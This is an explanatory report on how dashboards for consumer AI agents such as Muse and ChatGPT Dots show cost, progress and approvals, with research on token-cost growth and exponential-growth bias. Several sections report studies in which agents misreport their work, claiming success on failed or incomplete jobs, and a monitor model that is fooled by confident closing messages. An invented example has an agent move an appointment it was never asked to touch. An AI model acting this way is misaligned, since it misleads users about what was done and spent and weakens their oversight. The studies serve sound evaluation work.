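# Designing agent dashboards that ordinary users notice and understand

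## What people see when they hand a task to an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser, email or a payment account. The delegator is the person who gives it the task and bears the result. A dashboard is the set of screens, messages and buttons the delegator uses to follow the work, learn what it costs and stop it. Software developers were the first to use agents heavily. In the autumn of 2026 large companies began offering agents for household errands, and many delegators are now nonexperts, people without a professional software background. The new agents keep working after the delegator closes the app, so a dashboard often has to reach someone who is busy with something else.

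Meta launched its agent Muse in the United States in September 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), people without technical experience can use it, in its own app or in WhatsApp, to book travel, send email, fill in forms and pay. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half. Regular use is lower. According to internal figures in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, a few weeks after the launch more than 3 million people were giving Muse at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million were using it in some way. The other million or so presumably opened it to read what it had sent them or to answer a request, which is the behaviour a dashboard depends on. By late October, about a quarter of those who had set Muse up were using it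 daily, according to remarks by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reported in Сизов's *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (2026).

OpenAI introduced its own always-on agents, called Dots, on 29 September, and opened them to Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Before that, a personal account generally needed the Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had nearly 100 million paying users at the end of the third quarter. That total includes the Go plan, which doesn't offer Dots, so it is only a loose upper limit on the number of people who could have a dot. OpenAI promotes dots for both work and home, and many of its everyday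 examples are household errands, such as catching a rise in the internet bill, starting a refund on a television that has gone on sale, and looking out for an apartment.

### One trip, signal by signal

In this invented example, Joan, a school secretary, wants to spend four days in Lisbon with her sister in March, for no more than $2,400 in all. At lunchtime she gives the job to an agent that can read and send her email, edit her calendar and pay with her card. Most of what she sees has a counterpart in Muse or ChatGPT.

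Before the agent starts work, Joan chooses a permission setting that determines much of what she will see later. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four levels for connected apps, though not every account or app offers all of them: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions, and allow everything. Muse can also do "low-risk" tasks without the user's approval, according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*. Joan picks the low-risk setting in ChatGPT because it sounds sensible. She has to guess what it covers, because OpenAI's help page gives examples of actions that may need extra review, such as sending an email, deleting a record or making a purchase, but no examples of low-risk actions.

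The agent then shows her a plan to compare flights, shortlist hotels, email her sister about dates, make the bookings, and put everything in the calendar. It waits for her to accept the plan, a step called plan approval. She accepts after reading only the first two lines.

A column of short entries grows on Joan's screen, showing that the agent has opened an airline's site, compared 22 fares and started two sub-agents to look at hotels. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task. Joan is looking at a trace, which is the record of steps, reasons and tool uses that an agent shows the person who gave it the task. ChatGPT has a similar feature for its GPT-6 Pro model. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), users can follow several agents' progress in the conversation and open a completed task to see what each agent did. Joan watches for a minute and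 goes back to work.

Forty minutes later she gets a text saying that the agent has found flights and is now checking hotels, with a progress bar at 70%. (Dots can also text their owners, in a test version for Pro users in the US.) The bar might show steps finished, time elapsed or something else, and these can differ a lot. A cost meter next to it shows that the task has used 45% of her monthly allowance.

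That meter measures the cost of running the agent, which is separate from the $2,400 for what the agent buys. Providers meter the running cost in tokens, units of text roughly the length of a short word, and a consumer plan usually converts them into credits or a share of an allowance before anyone sees them. OpenAI tells new users that longer or more complex tasks may take more time and use more credits. Muse is free for most people, with plans at $20 and $100 a month for heavier use, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*. During Dots' first month, OpenAI did not count its use against most subscribers' allowances. So a nonexpert may never see the running cost as a sum of money, and finds out about it when her allowance runs out.

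At three o'clock her phone buzzes because the fare has gone up $140 since noon. This is an alert, a message meant to get her attention while the agent keeps working.

Twenty minutes later, Joan gets an approval prompt, a request to allow one particular action. It shows the airline, two seats, a total of $1,312 and the card to charge, and she confirms with a fingerprint. The screen resembles ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment feature. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) describes how users review the items and the total, choose a card and pass a check such as Face ID. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) specifies a security check for every purchase. Earlier that afternoon, Joan answered a prompt about blocking out the travel dates in her calendar. It had buttons for "deny", "allow once" and "always allow", and she pressed "always allow".

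In the evening she reads the final report. The agent has booked the flights and hotel for $2,310 in total. Near the bottom, she nearly misses that it has also moved her dental appointment, which clashed with the flight home, to mid-April. She never asked for that, so it is overreach, an action that goes beyond the task. The agent didn't prompt her first because she had waived prompts for the calendar.

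*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, by the Microsoft researchers Bansal and Vaughan and their co-authors, lists five things an agent has to convey to its user: what it can do, what it is about to do, what it is doing now, what side effects it has had, and whether it reached the goal. Joan's plan, trace and final report cover most of these, and the dental appointment is a clear example of a side effect. None of the five is specifically about cost, which may be what a user on a budget most wants to know.

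### Five designs

Joan's afternoon included several ways of keeping a person informed or in control. Five of them recur across products. They are easiest to tell apart by what happens when the person who delegated the task does nothing, as busy nonexperts often will.

| Design | Who must act | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Passive display (trace, progress bar, cost meter) | The person, without any reminder | Work and spending continue |
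| Alert | The person, after a message | Work and spending continue |
| Checkpoint (approval prompt, plan approval) | The person, before the next step | The work waits |
| Hard cap (limit on spending, time or steps) | The person or provider in advance, then software | The work halts at the limit, if somebody set one |
| Automatic reviewer | A model | Work continues, except for actions the model blocks or refers to the person |

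A passive display and an alert fail in the same way, because Joan could have ignored either one and the agent would have gone on comparing hotels. The alert's only advantage is that she doesn't have to remember to look. The final report she receives isn't comparable to either, because it arrives after the money has been spent.

When an agent reaches a checkpoint, it waits until the person answers. In software from Cubeo AI, a small vendor, an unanswered approval card stays in the chat until the person comes back, and requests from sub-agents appear in the same place, so they are easy to find. Waiting prevents unapproved spending, but a cheap fare may be gone by evening. Designers could instead let the prompt expire, but it remains a checkpoint only if no answer counts as a refusal. If no answer counts as consent, the prompt is an alert with a countdown, however its button is labelled.

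"Always allow" also changes the design. Once Joan had pressed it, calendar changes went from a checkpoint to a passive display, and she could find out about them only from the trace or the report. OpenAI does not offer "always allow" for actions that require additional safety review. But the companies have commercial reasons to want fewer stops. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps to complete a sale (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). It would lose that fee if a user abandoned the purchase at a prompt. Steele reports that OpenAI eventually wants agents to have more control over purchases.

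Only the agent's own reading of Joan's request enforces her $2,400 limit, though it looks like a hard cap. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) raises the same objection to written rules for coding agents, where the model that might go wrong also applies the rule. A hard cap works from outside the agent, as when a card declines payments above a set sum. Limits in actual products have to be checked case by case to see whether they stop anything. One example is in a limited preview of ChatGPT, where subscribers can set how much of their allowance each outside app may use. A cap can also stop a task partway. If Joan's had taken effect after the flights were booked but before the hotel was, she would have had two seats to Lisbon and no hotel.

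An automatic reviewer is a model that checks an agent's actions in place of a person and allows them, blocks them or escalates them to the user. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes one in Muse, called Sentinel. An escalated action reaches the user as an ordinary checkpoint, so the reviewer determines which checkpoints the user sees. Sentinel is always on, and according to Meta, nothing Muse does reaches the internet without its approval. In ChatGPT's desktop app, automatic review is optional. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its guide to permissions, recommends starting with a mode that pauses for the user's approval, and users must turn on "auto-review" in the settings before they can select it.

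### What a signal has to achieve

Suppose the 45% on Joan's cost meter was a bad sign because the sub-agents were using up her allowance searching for hotels she would never choose. For the meter to help, she has to see it, understand it (including what the 45% is a percentage of), and believe it even when the progress bar beside it suggests that the job is nearly finished. Then she has to respond appropriately, which requires a suitable control. If the only button is "cancel", she may lose the held fares when she stops the wasteful search.

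A signal leads to a fitting action only if all four of these conditions are met. If each is met nine times out of ten, given that the earlier ones have been, the signal succeeds about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Making the alert louder improves only the chance that people see it.

Users shouldn't believe every signal from an agent, because some are wrong. For example, an agent may report a booking that never went through, and the user ought to doubt that report. Many alerts also need no action. A good signal is one that people believe when it is true and act on when action would help, so designers learn little from simply counting how many people responded.

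This scheme resembles an older one by the psychologist Herbert Clark, which Bansal and colleagues draw on. Clark analysed conversation as several levels of coordination that happen at once: the speakers keep a channel open, recognise each other's signals, work out what the other intends, and manage the back-and-forth. The first three levels are close to seeing and understanding. Clark's scheme has no separate level for belief, but Joan has to decide whether a machine's account of its own work is true without having watched it work.

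The five designs depend on different stages. A trace requires all four from a user who may not be looking. A checkpoint almost guarantees that she sees something, because the agent waits for her answer, but approving a payment with a fingerprint doesn't prove that she understood the total. A hard cap requires none of the four while the agent runs, but she has to understand what a reasonable limit would be before the task begins. An automatic reviewer mostly replaces her judgment with a model's.

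### Where the evidence comes from

No single kind of study covers everything from what an agent does to what its user notices and understands. Measurements of agents at work establish what a task costs and how far along it is, which an accurate meter would have to show, but they involve no users. Laboratory experiments on how people judge quantities that grow by a constant factor can partly answer whether people would understand such a meter. Much of the research on attention predates today's agents and concerns alarms, security warnings and machines that usually work. It includes the best evidence on habituation, the weakening response to a repeated signal that turns approvals into a reflex. Unlike Joan, the people in those studies were often professionals on duty.

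Trials with agents come closer to her situation. By randomly assigning people to different designs, researchers can show that a design caused a difference, though participants usually know they are in a study and rarely stand to lose their own money. Usability studies follow fewer people more closely and are good at finding where someone gets lost. Companies' usage records cover very many people with real stakes, but a recorded click on "allow" doesn't show whether the person read the card. Learning people's reasons requires interviews, surveys and complaints, which overrepresent people with something to complain about. Incidents such as runaway bills show that a failure can happen, but not how often it does.

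Most of the agent studies used developers, probably mainly because coding agents were in daily use well before Muse and Dots appeared in September 2026, and a study takes months to run. Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent products as of April 2026, and the ones they name as typical, such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, are mostly programming tools. They also found that researchers had paid remarkably little attention to the limits of the people who must configure, approve and oversee agents. Coding is also convenient to study because researchers can run tests to check whether a program works, which they can't do to find out whether someone likes a hotel.

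Results from developers may not apply to ordinary users. A developer can often read the command that a prompt asks about, has some idea what a token costs, and can usually restore an earlier version of a file, whereas an ordinary user cannot unsend an email. Studies of developers therefore probably overstate how well ordinary users would do with designs that depend on reading and understanding. They could also overstate how much ordinary users would get used to approval prompts and stop paying attention, because a single coding task can set off dozens of prompts, while planning a trip to Lisbon might need five.

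## Measurements of what agents spend and how far along they are

Joan's meter stood at 45% of her monthly allowance with the job unfinished, and she wanted to know how high it would go. This is hard to predict because an agent's spending speeds up as it works. The language model inside an agent retains nothing between calls, so for every step the agent's software sends it the whole job so far: the instructions, Joan's request, the pages the agent has read and the decisions it has made. The provider charges for all of it each time. Each cycle is called a round, and later rounds cost more than earlier ones because there is more to send.

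### Why the cost accelerates

Suppose the first round sends c tokens and each round adds d tokens to the conversation. Round n then sends c + (n − 1)d tokens, and adding up the rounds gives:

total input after n rounds = cn + dn(n − 1)/2

If c = 10,000, for an agent with long instructions, and d = 2,000, for a fairly short web page in each round, the agent has sent 100,000 + 90,000 = 190,000 tokens after 10 rounds. After 100 rounds it has sent 1,000,000 + 9,900,000 = 10.9 million. The job is ten times as long but uses 57 times as many tokens, because the second term grows with the square of n (quadratic growth).

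*TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes how a single step increases the number of tokens that later calls use. If a step leaves g extra tokens in the conversation and n calls follow it, those calls use n × g more tokens in total. For example, a 5,000-token hotel page that the agent reads in round 5 of 50 is sent back to the model 45 times, which adds 225,000 tokens, while the same page read in round 49 adds 5,000.

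Providers reduce this cost with prompt caching. When a request begins with exactly the same text as a recent one, the provider reuses its earlier computation for that part and charges roughly a tenth of the normal price. The table uses GPT-5 prices of $1.25 per million input tokens and $0.125 per million cached input tokens, as listed in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026). It assumes that caching works every time and leaves out the cost of the text the model writes.

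| Rounds | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 190,000 | $0.24 | $0.06 |
| 50 | 2.95 million | $3.69 | $0.49 |
| 100 | 10.9 million | $13.63 | $1.60 |

Caching cuts the cost of the longest job by 88%, but cost still grows faster than the number of rounds, so a job with ten times as many rounds costs about 29 times as much. Savings in practice are somewhat smaller: *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) reports that caching saved web-research agents 41% to 80%, depending on the model. Most of the savings came from the agents' fixed instructions, which ran to 10,000 tokens, so an agent with shorter instructions would presumably save less.

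Caches also expire. *Silent and Costly* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic at one point cut its default cache lifetime from an hour to five minutes. With the shorter lifetime, if Joan took twenty minutes to answer an approval prompt after round 50, the cache would expire and the provider would have to process 110,000 tokens again. Round 51 would then cost about 14 cents instead of less than 2, and her meter would jump although the agent had done nothing unusual.

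Sub-agents can cause steeper growth. If an agent starts three sub-agents and each of those starts three more, there are 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 agents after two generations. After five there are 364. Each new generation roughly triples the total, so the growth is exponential, which people are known to underestimate. Bai and colleagues also call the growth of input tokens "exponential", but they carried the conversation forward unchanged from round to round, which makes that growth quadratic. A warning that relies on hourly checks will often catch a quadratic job in time, but it may be useless against an exponential one.

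Agents do start sub-agents without being told to. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents files to review and let them decide whether to use sub-agents. Claude Sonnet 5 started sub-agents in 61 of 100 runs and Claude Fable 5 in 44. A provider can rule out the explosion by not letting sub-agents start their own. The cost is then only that of several quadratic jobs at once.

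### The same job at different prices

Bai and colleagues made the most complete measurements of what agents spend. They had eight models attempt 500 software fixes from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs with tests that show whether a fix works. Each model attempted each fix four times, for a total of 16,000 runs. The models included GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all now at least a year old, and no users took part. An average fix used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code. In Sonnet 4.5's runs, which they examined most closely, re-reading the conversation cost the most at every stage, even at the lower price for cached tokens.

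On average over the 500 tasks, the most expensive of a model's four runs at a task cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In the most extreme case, runs of the same task differed by 30 times. Somebody who gives an agent the same job several times should therefore expect the price to vary by a factor of about two, and occasionally by much more. Four runs is also a small sample, and extra runs could only widen the gap.

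Bai and colleagues ranked each task's four runs by cost and found that the success rate rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the agents went back to view and edit the same files much more often, which suggests they were repeating work without making progress. This doesn't mean that somebody should have stopped those runs early, because struggling leads an agent to spend more, and many of the expensive runs eventually succeeded.

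The difficulty of a repair was a weak guide to how many tokens an agent would use on it. Professional developers had estimated how long each repair would take a human, and the rank correlation between their estimates and the tokens used was only 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. About 7% of the repairs they put at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average repair they put at over an hour. If experts' estimates in their own field predict token use this poorly, a school secretary probably can't tell whether the flights or the hotels will use more of her allowance.

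The agents weren't much better at predicting token use. Bai and colleagues let each model inspect the software and then predict how many tokens the repair would take, without carrying it out. The best correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, which accounts for about 15% of the variation, and all the models tended to guess too low. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice as much on the prediction as on the repair, while GPT-5.2's prediction took less than 6% of what it spent on the repair.

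### Forecasts that change during the job

Estimating what a job will use is hard at the outset because the agent has seen nothing yet, so *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asks for a new estimate at every step. Five models worked on puzzles, web searches, software repairs and a simulated warehouse. At each step, they had to give a range for how much more the job would use or declare the job impossible. Across all 20 pairings of model and task, ranges that missed the actual amount were more often too low than too high.

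Jobs that were going to fail were the bigger problem. With 60% of the budget gone, the models still rated such jobs feasible more than 70% of the time, and that rate dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the budget. Stopping a run the first time the model rated it impossible would still have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens used on failed runs, depending on the model, but it would have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

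Ouyang and colleagues had more success forecasting with an ordinary statistical model than by asking the agent. They trained the model on records of earlier runs, and it made forecasts from things the system could count, such as the length of the conversation, the items left on the plan and the number of calls without progress. They meant its ranges to contain the true figure 90% of the time. At the start of a job, the model's ranges did so 82% of the time, compared with 52.7% for the agents' own ranges, partly because the model's were about twice as wide. Once work was under way, the model's ranges shrank by half and contained the true figure 91% of the time.

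On an unfamiliar kind of task, this method did worse than the agents' own guesses until it was given about 20 examples. A company that runs errands for millions of people can presumably find that many examples of a task such as planning a trip to Lisbon.

### What a cost meter can honestly show

Spending so far is the most reliable number available, because the system counts it rather than predicting it, but it can still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues collected 120 caching faults that developers had fixed in ten popular open-source agents, and 108 of them had caused no error message. In 86 of those cases, the agent kept paying full price for text that should have been discounted. In one agent, rebuilding the instructions on every turn raised costs by about 75%. In the other 22 cases, caching worked but the usage figures were wrong, which would have misled any developer who checked them. We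 can't tell from this collection how common such faults are, because it contains only those that somebody noticed.

Calculating the rate of spending takes only the same count and a clock. The rate is worth showing because it reveals when spending is speeding up. Joan might read that 8% of her allowance was spent in the last ten minutes and 5% in the ten minutes before that. She couldn't see this from a total unless she remembered what it was earlier.

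The evidence favours showing a job's expected total usage as a range, based on records of similar jobs rather than the agent's own guess. A range such as "Likely to use between 60% and 95% of your allowance" is unsatisfying to read, but a single figure such as 70% would usually be wrong, and probably too low if it came from the agent.

A meter could also show signs of a stall, such as when the agent has opened the same page six times or made no progress on its plan for half an hour. These signs are a good reason to look at what the agent is doing, but they don't prove that something is wrong, since an agent may reopen a page to check a price before it pays.

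### Percent done

A progress bar shows how much of a total is done, so it needs a total. A program that copies files can measure their size before it starts, but an agent looking for a hotel can't determine in advance how many pages it will have to open.

If the agent has made a plan, its progress can be measured against the planned steps. *JS²* (2026), a system that schedules the work of many agents on shared computers, subtracts the steps completed from the steps planned to get the number left. Without a plan, it estimates that number from similar past tasks. *EffGen* (2026), a toolkit for building agents, calculates the percentage complete by adding up the finished pieces of work, counting each piece in progress as half done, and dividing by the estimated total. Below 10%, it marks the time remaining as unknown.

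Joan's plan had five items. With two finished and one in progress, this method gives 2.5/5, or 50%. If the agent then finds that every hotel on its list is full and adds three items, the bar drops to 2.5/8, or 31%. The calculation is correct, but the bar would look broken to Joan, and a designer might do better to write "2 of 5 steps done, more may be added".

Progress in steps is also a poor guide to token use. When Joan's bar showed 70%, her meter showed 45%. If token use rose in proportion to progress, the job would finish at 64% of her allowance. But if the bar counted rounds and the job followed the 100-round example above, the first 70 rounds would account for only 51% of the tokens, and the job would finish at about 89%, or about 84% with caching. Joan would have badly underestimated the job's token use by assuming proportionality, even though both readings were accurate.

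Time is easier to get right if the software around the model measures it, because the software has a clock and the model has no access to the time that passes while it works. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found that models' advance estimates for six multi-step tasks were wrong by a factor of five to ten. Asked afterwards, GPT-4o estimated that jobs that had run for ten minutes had taken 30 seconds. These were older models, but software can time the work of any model.

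### The agent's own account

Some progress reports are measurements, as when the system finds a booking in the airline's records. Others are sentences or numbers that the model has written about its own progress. The two kinds can look identical on a dashboard. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a shopping agent estimates its progress at 10% after a search, 35% after picking a mouse, 70% with the mouse in the basket and 90% after pressing "buy now", when the task was already complete. The agent guessed these figures without counting anything.

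*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) tested whether agents report their own progress accurately. Models acted as customer-service agents for a simulated phone company and had to end every message with one of four labels: still gathering information, ready to act with nothing changed yet, something changed but unfinished, or complete. A program compared each label with the state of the account. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right more than 90% of the time before they had changed anything and nearly 90% of the time after the job was complete, but only 6% to 12% of the time when they had changed something and still had work to do.

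Most of the wrong labels named a stage that the agent had already left. This error can be harmful when money is involved. Joan might read that nothing has changed yet and cancel the job, then find that the agent had already bought two seats to Lisbon.

When the researchers ignored its formatting, GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, got every middle label right but recognised only 48% of completed jobs as complete. Some of these errors may be reasonable, since many came before the customer had confirmed that the problem was gone. Newer models avoid the more dangerous mistake, at least in this test, but a user may now wait for a job that is already finished.

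Final reports tend to err the other way. Smyth and colleagues asked twelve models to review sets of files and explain what they had covered. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, and in 80.4% of those runs, its report either described the review as complete or didn't mention the unread files. The test was lenient because a file counted as read if the agent had read a single line of it.

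The same weakness appears in real work, but less often. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from developers' sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate set of cases, where a user had objected and the agent had admitted the error, the most common fault was overstated success, and users needed an average of 4.3 more messages to sort out the problem. Those users were developers, who could run the program and see that it still failed.

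The closest tests to Joan's situation use everyday apps and shopping sites. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims with the databases behind a set of simulated personal apps. Agents that explicitly announce when they have finished falsely claimed success in 75.8% of the jobs they failed, so when such an agent fails, its user will usually be told that it succeeded.

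A second model that only reads the agent's messages is a weak safeguard because, as Advani also found, it tends to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the task is done. Checking the actual result works better. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), the researchers asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to return an item to Amazon and faked the site's reply so that the return appeared to succeed. The agent declared the job finished at step five without opening the order page, which would have shown that there was no return.

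## Experiments on how people judge exponential growth

Even with a perfectly accurate meter, Joan would have to forecast where its reading was heading. If it showed 6% at two o'clock and 12% half an hour later, she would need that forecast to decide whether to go back to work or step in. Psychologists have studied such forecasts for half a century. Their participants were mostly students and members of the public rather than developers, so they were more like Joan than the people in most agent studies are, but none of the experiments described here involved an agent.

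### The classic demonstration

In 1975 Wagenaar and Sagaria gave people the start of a series, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to continue it. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so five steps later the series reaches roughly 22,000. Wagenaar and Timmers reported in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978) that people correctly multiplied by a constant factor, but usually used an exponent less than a fifth of the correct one. Someone who used exactly a fifth would multiply by about 1.2 at each step instead of 2.7, and reach only about 400. This tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant factor is called exponential-growth bias.

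People can underestimate exponential growth more when they see more readings. Wagenaar and Timmers described the same curves to 128 psychology students with three, five or seven readings and gave them 20 seconds for each forecast. Students who saw three readings gave forecasts about three times as high as those who saw seven, and so were closer to the truth. This is probably because frequent readings differ little from one to the next, which makes the growth look slow. A meter that refreshes every few seconds may therefore be worse for forecasting than one that compares readings half an hour apart. But the students who saw three readings were no more sensitive to how fast a series was growing. They were just more willing to name a large number, so widely spaced readings might also alarm people about slow growth.

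Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people do much better with falling series, although only about a quarter of those who saw the falling series as numbers forecast correctly. A meter would match such a series more closely if it showed how long each further 1% of the allowance lasts, which might fall from 200 seconds to 100 to 50, than if it showed the allowance remaining. If usage goes from 6% to 12% to 24%, the remainder goes from 94% to 88% to 76%, which is the same accelerating curve upside down.

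### A model of the error

The economists Levy and Tasoff (2012), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, model the bias as partial neglect of compounding. For something that starts at 1 and grows at a constant rate i, a person expects its size after T periods to be:

(1 + αi)ᵀ + (1 − α)iT

The number α measures accuracy. A person estimates the total as if a fraction α of the growth were reinvested and compounded, while the rest was set aside and earned nothing. When α is 1, the formula gives the correct answer, (1 + i)ᵀ, and when α is 0, it gives a straight line, 1 + iT. In the paper's example, a dollar that earns 9% for ten periods becomes $2.37, but a person with α = 0 expects $1.90.

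That error is small because the growth is slow. Suppose instead that Joan's agent has used 1% of her allowance, and that usage doubles every ten minutes because its sub-agents keep starting more sub-agents. Then i = 1 for each ten-minute period. The first column of forecasts uses α = 0.53, the median that Levy and Tasoff found among Americans.

| Minutes from now | Actual usage | Forecast with α = 0.53 | Forecast with α = 0 |
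|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 30 | 8% | 5% | 4% |
| 60 | 64% | 16% | 7% |
| 70 | Allowance gone | 23% | 8% |

The allowance runs out after 66 minutes. The median person expects it to last 107 minutes, and the fully biased person expects 16.5 hours. Both predict the first ten minutes correctly because nothing has compounded yet, so an early check could give both unwarranted confidence.

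The error also depends on the length of the periods a designer uses to state growth. With shorter periods, growth compounds more often, so users have more compounding to overlook. Levy and Tasoff point out in the final version of their paper that lenders can exploit this, and that the market leader in British payday loans advertised "1 percent per day". A meter reading "up 1% a minute" would have the same fault, because users could fail to realize that usage doubles in 70 minutes at that rate.

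### Household money, and whether people seek help

To measure the bias, Levy and Tasoff put ten questions about growing assets to 569 Americans from a panel built to represent the population. Participants had a week, earned more for accurate answers, and could use a calculator or ask a friend. A third had an α of zero, and 4% were fully accurate. Accuracy was unrelated to age or education. A graph of the growth, which participants could adjust to any time span, didn't help, possibly because the people it would have helped were already using tools. The 6% who said they had used an online calculator did much better, but they may have been better at such questions anyway.

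People make the same mistake when judging real loans. In Stango and Zinman's *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink*, the typical consumer underestimated the interest rate by about 30 percentage points when shown repayments that implied an annual rate of 50%. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) found that more biased households borrow more and save less, even after allowing for many other differences between households. Similarly, in Levy and Tasoff's comparison, fully accurate people held 55% to 90% more in assets than fully biased people of similar income, age and education. These correlations can't establish that the bias caused the difference, because people who save a lot may learn about compounding by watching their savings grow.

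A change in American law comes closer to showing what a display can do. Levy and Tasoff describe a later study by Stango and Zinman of what happened after the law made lenders disclose the annual percentage rate. Before that, the most biased borrowers had paid higher rates than the least biased. The gap narrowed where the authorities enforced disclosure. The borrowers presumably hadn't become better at arithmetic, but lenders now had to calculate the rate and print it.

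Leaving users to ask for that calculation would probably fail, because most don't realise how much they need it. In *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence*, Levy and Tasoff (2016) tested this with 96 students in California, who could earn up to $25 for an accurate answer. Unaided students averaged $11.33, so the correct answer would have earned them another $13.67 on average, but they were willing to pay only $5.70 for it. The least accurate students tended to be the most overconfident. Students also offered an average of $4.59 for a spreadsheet that made no significant difference to their results.

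In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) also found that people overrate their own accuracy and often offer far more for a calculator than it is worth to them. In both experiments, people misjudged the value of tools. Among Stango and Zinman's households, however, the more biased ones used financial advice more and gained more from it. But a household may consult an adviser for many reasons, and Joan is unlikely to consult anyone about a hotel search. A "forecast my usage" button would reach only users who already suspected a problem, so the forecast should be on the screen from the start.

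### Experiments during the pandemic

In March 2020 the spread of COVID-19 gave researchers an exponential process that many people were already following. In *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020) showed 334 people in 43 countries three weekly counts of COVID-19 cases from unnamed countries and paid them for accurate forecasts of the next two weeks. In the later phase of the outbreaks, cases averaged 17,450 in the fourth week and 55,934 in the fifth, while the median forecasts were 9,500 and 18,000. Participants expected growth to speed up, but by much less than it did. Those who saw the three counts as plain numbers made smaller errors than those who saw them on a graph.

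People also misjudge recent growth. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked Americans to guess the case totals for the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth by 46%. Joan could also underestimate the growth on her meter if she remembered an earlier reading as higher than it was. Showing that reading next to the current one would prevent this.

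Lammers and colleagues then tested two corrections. A three-sentence warning made guesses about past growth more accurate, though still too low. The warning included the fact that cases were doubling every three days, so the improvement may have come from that fact rather than the rest of the warning. In the other experiment, everyone learned the doubling time and forecast cases 15 days ahead. Participants who first estimated the total at four points along the way, three days apart, gave final forecasts 2.7 times as high as those of participants who estimated only the final total.

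This seems to conflict with older work by Wagenaar and Timmers, who report that forecasting year by year was no better than forecasting in one large step. The results probably differ because Lammers and colleagues' participants knew the doubling time and forecast in steps of that length, so they only had to double the previous number each time. In the older experiments, people had to work out the growth factor themselves, and they repeated the same mistaken factor at every step.

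*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) provides the most useful comparison for a cost meter. Schonger and Sele described an outbreak that starts with 974 cases to 459 students at Swiss universities, none of whom studied science or engineering. They told some students the daily growth rate and others the doubling time. Some students estimated the number of cases after 30 days, and others estimated how long it would take to reach a million. They were asked not to use calculators.

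| What students knew | What they estimated | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who underestimated the growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 26% a day | Cases after 30 days | About 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubles every 3 days | Cases after 30 days | About 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |
| Grows 26% a day | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| Doubles every 3 days | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 21% |

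The four groups were judging nearly the same outbreak. Levy and Tasoff's model can't account for these results, because anyone who expects too few cases after 30 days should also expect the millionth case too late. Under the model, a student with an α of 0.53 would have answered 54 days for growth of 26% a day. The bias therefore depends heavily on the question, and a designer can choose a question that people answer well.

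Some students may have answered 30 days correctly by guessing, since it is a natural guess for someone with no idea. However, the median was also exactly right when students were given doubling times and the answer was 80 days. The last column counts only students who expected the million too late, and some expected it too soon. On a cost meter, expecting it too soon would be the safer mistake, but it could still lead someone to cancel a job that was going well.

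Students were especially bad at estimating the effect of slower growth. Those who worked with growth rates estimated that cutting the rate from 26% to 9% would avoid 8,600 cases in 30 days, when the right answer was about 986,000. Joan faces a similar question when she wonders whether to stop the sub-agents now or let them finish.

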